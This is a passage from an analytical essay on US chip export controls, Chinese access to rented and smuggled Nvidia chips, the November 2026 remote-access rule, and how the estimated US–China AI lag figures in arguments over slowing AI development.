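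| US computing power relative to China's | Lag implied by compute alone | Lag after subtracting six months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 12.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 8 times | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 4 times | 6.3 months | 0.3 months |

On these assumptions, four times as many chips would have let Chinese developers catch up. But the assumptions are generous, because a developer close to the frontier has less to copy. The six months would therefore shrink as the gap narrowed.

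The controls also explain only part of the 16-fold ratio. Chan told the House committee that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, lack capital as well as chips. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and no Chinese company could have matched that even if Nvidia had been free to sell to it. Without the controls, the gap could plausibly have been a few months shorter, but parity is harder to believe.

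The opposite case is that scarcity made Chinese developers better. Chan argues that they pursued efficiency "largely out of necessity", and that it became more central to their research than it is to that of American laboratories. Moonshot AI, for example, developed a version of the attention mechanism that can handle inputs of up to a million tokens with much less computation. Since 2022, Chinese developers have also become a market for Chinese chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips made up 41% of it in 2025. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* quotes a forecast by the bank UBS that domestic suppliers could provide nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028.

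The argument that scarcity helped is stronger for chips than for models. Chinese developers were already economising before the controls, as Alibaba did with M6-10T in 2021, and efficient methods are more useful to a laboratory with more chips. Showing that scarcity helped Chinese models would require evidence that researchers found methods they would otherwise have missed, and that these methods helped more than the missing chips would have. Chan claims only that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term.

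Even the long-term effect of the controls is uncertain. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, a fast memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. The chip factory that Huawei depends on can't yet make the most advanced processors. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and attributes this largely to export controls, including the ban since 2019 on selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines. If that is right, the controls on machinery have worked far better than the controls on chips. The scores of Chinese models are weak evidence about the machinery controls either way, because developers trained many of those models on American chips.

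### Rented and smuggled chips

80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. They carried their training data in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives, because sending it over the internet might have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

Estimates vary on how much such arrangements matter. The Institute for Progress attributes nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power to remote access and a further fifth to smuggling. ChinaTalk put remote access at more than a third in April 2026 but, using a new model, revised that to roughly a fifth for November. The newsletter argues that this overall share understates the importance of remote access, because the overseas clusters are larger than those Chinese companies can build with domestic chips. It estimates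 that remote access provides a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but asks readers to treat its numbers as illustrative.

These shares support the defenders of the controls, since Chinese models trained on rented Nvidia chips can't show how Chinese developers would do without Nvidia chips. Some evidence also suggests that enforcement works where governments try it. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. However, that figure covers only imported servers, and companies that rent don't need to import them.

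It is debatable whether renting counts as a leak. The *Financial Times* described the leases as compliant with American rules, and a data centre operator in Singapore told the paper the same. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November 2026 rule in a statement, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), about loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years". If a government leaves a legal route open for three years, it is fair to conclude that the controls, as written and enforced, did not keep China years behind. They could still have made computing power scarcer and more expensive.

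### The rental rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule in mid-November as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions. It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the main terms:

- Exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries.
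- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for chips. That is about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't get under the limit by splitting a cluster.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for buyers with American headquarters.
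- Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

ChinaTalk modelled how much later China's installed computing power would reach a given level because of the rule, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. In this model, every ten percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop somewhat more than half of the rentals to cause the six-month delay in the article's title.

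ChinaTalk isn't sure that it will. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and the largest operator in the Malaysian state of Johor earns 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. The rule also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and notes that the department would decide on licences case by case, with no stated criteria. The model measures only computing power, and ChinaTalk expects the gap between the AI models themselves to be narrower, because followers can copy.

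### Delayed releases and the nine-month figure

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported the first delays, citing anonymous sources. The Business Times carries the full report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. One source thought the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, which could delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

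Reuters did not say how far behind American models this would leave the Chinese ones. A day later, Ahmed, writing in the technology magazine *Tom's Hardware*, suggested a gap of nine months, which is the magazine's own estimate.

A longer release cycle does lengthen the average lag, though. Suppose a company's models are three months behind at release and American models improve steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next release and averages six. If it releases one a year, the lag grows from three months to 15 and averages nine. The average lag is therefore three months longer, even if each new model is as close to the frontier as before. The effect would be smaller for China as a whole if other developers released models in between.

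The rule of 19 November can't have caused much of the delay that Reuters found. Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.5 in the month the rule took effect, and one source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that losing access to American models' outputs affects post-training, and so the intermediate releases, fairly soon, while the loss of overseas chips will take longer to show because it affects the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

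The export controls also affect companies differently. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot AI and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, much as Tsai described in 2024. Smaller companies have smaller reserves. Moonshot AI has been looking for computing power in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

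The anonymous sources have some support on the record. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. A listed company has little reason to invent such problems, though companies under pressure may exaggerate them to win help from Beijing or patience from investors. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If stockpiled chips soften the impact again, models released in early 2027 will be as poor a test of the rental rule as R1 was of the earlier rules.

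### One gap, opposite policies

In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding argued that Washington had time to regulate AI at home because Chinese models were years behind. By 2026 opponents of regulation were citing a lag of only months to argue that there was no time. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted.

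Both sides of the dispute over chips also cite the short lag. Moolenaar takes it as a reason to close the remaining routes, while Huang takes it as a reason to sell, arguing that Nvidia has lost the Chinese market because of the controls and that Chinese developers should go on using American technology. Huang has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the growth of China's own chip industry since 2022 is evidence for it. 80,000 Hours counters that American companies are short of chips themselves. Amazon has said that it can't meet demand for computing power in 2026 or 2027, so a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer, usually an American one. 80,000 Hours also finds it odd that Sacks counted every month of the lag while pushing to loosen the limits on Nvidia's sales abroad.

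Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants both tighter export controls and slower AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of September 2026 that Qian quotes, he argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. If they slow down by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible", to leave room for caution. His reasoning is sound if Chinese developers would keep their present pace, and he has good reason to worry because Chinese rivals have recently been a few months behind. Anthropic competes with those rivals, which is a reason to check his argument but does not refute it.

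Amodei and the 2023 essay both assume that a larger lead leaves more room for regulation. Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, none had a clear answer. She infers from the policies on offer that the unspoken answer is "the larger, the better", and fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

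Qian's best evidence is that the measured lead has not reassured anyone. Americans respond to it by citing China's other strengths, such as its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much power as the United States, but Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. She argues that such strengths would make little difference during a slowdown.

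Amodei could answer that his rule needs no threshold, because a lead of six months allows a delay of up to six months and a larger lead allows a longer one. The rule does limit how long the delay can be, but Qian asked when a government should stop widening the lead and start using it, and the rule doesn't settle that.

The rule is also hard to apply because it requires a forecast of how long Chinese developers would take to pass American ones that had slowed down. Most published figures instead measure past lags at release. A slowdown would change the followers' speed too, since they would have fewer new American models to learn from, and nobody has measured by how much. Even the past lags for 2026 range from 64 days to about eight months, depending on the model and the test, so a government that decided to slow down by exactly the American lead would not know whether that meant two months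 or eight.
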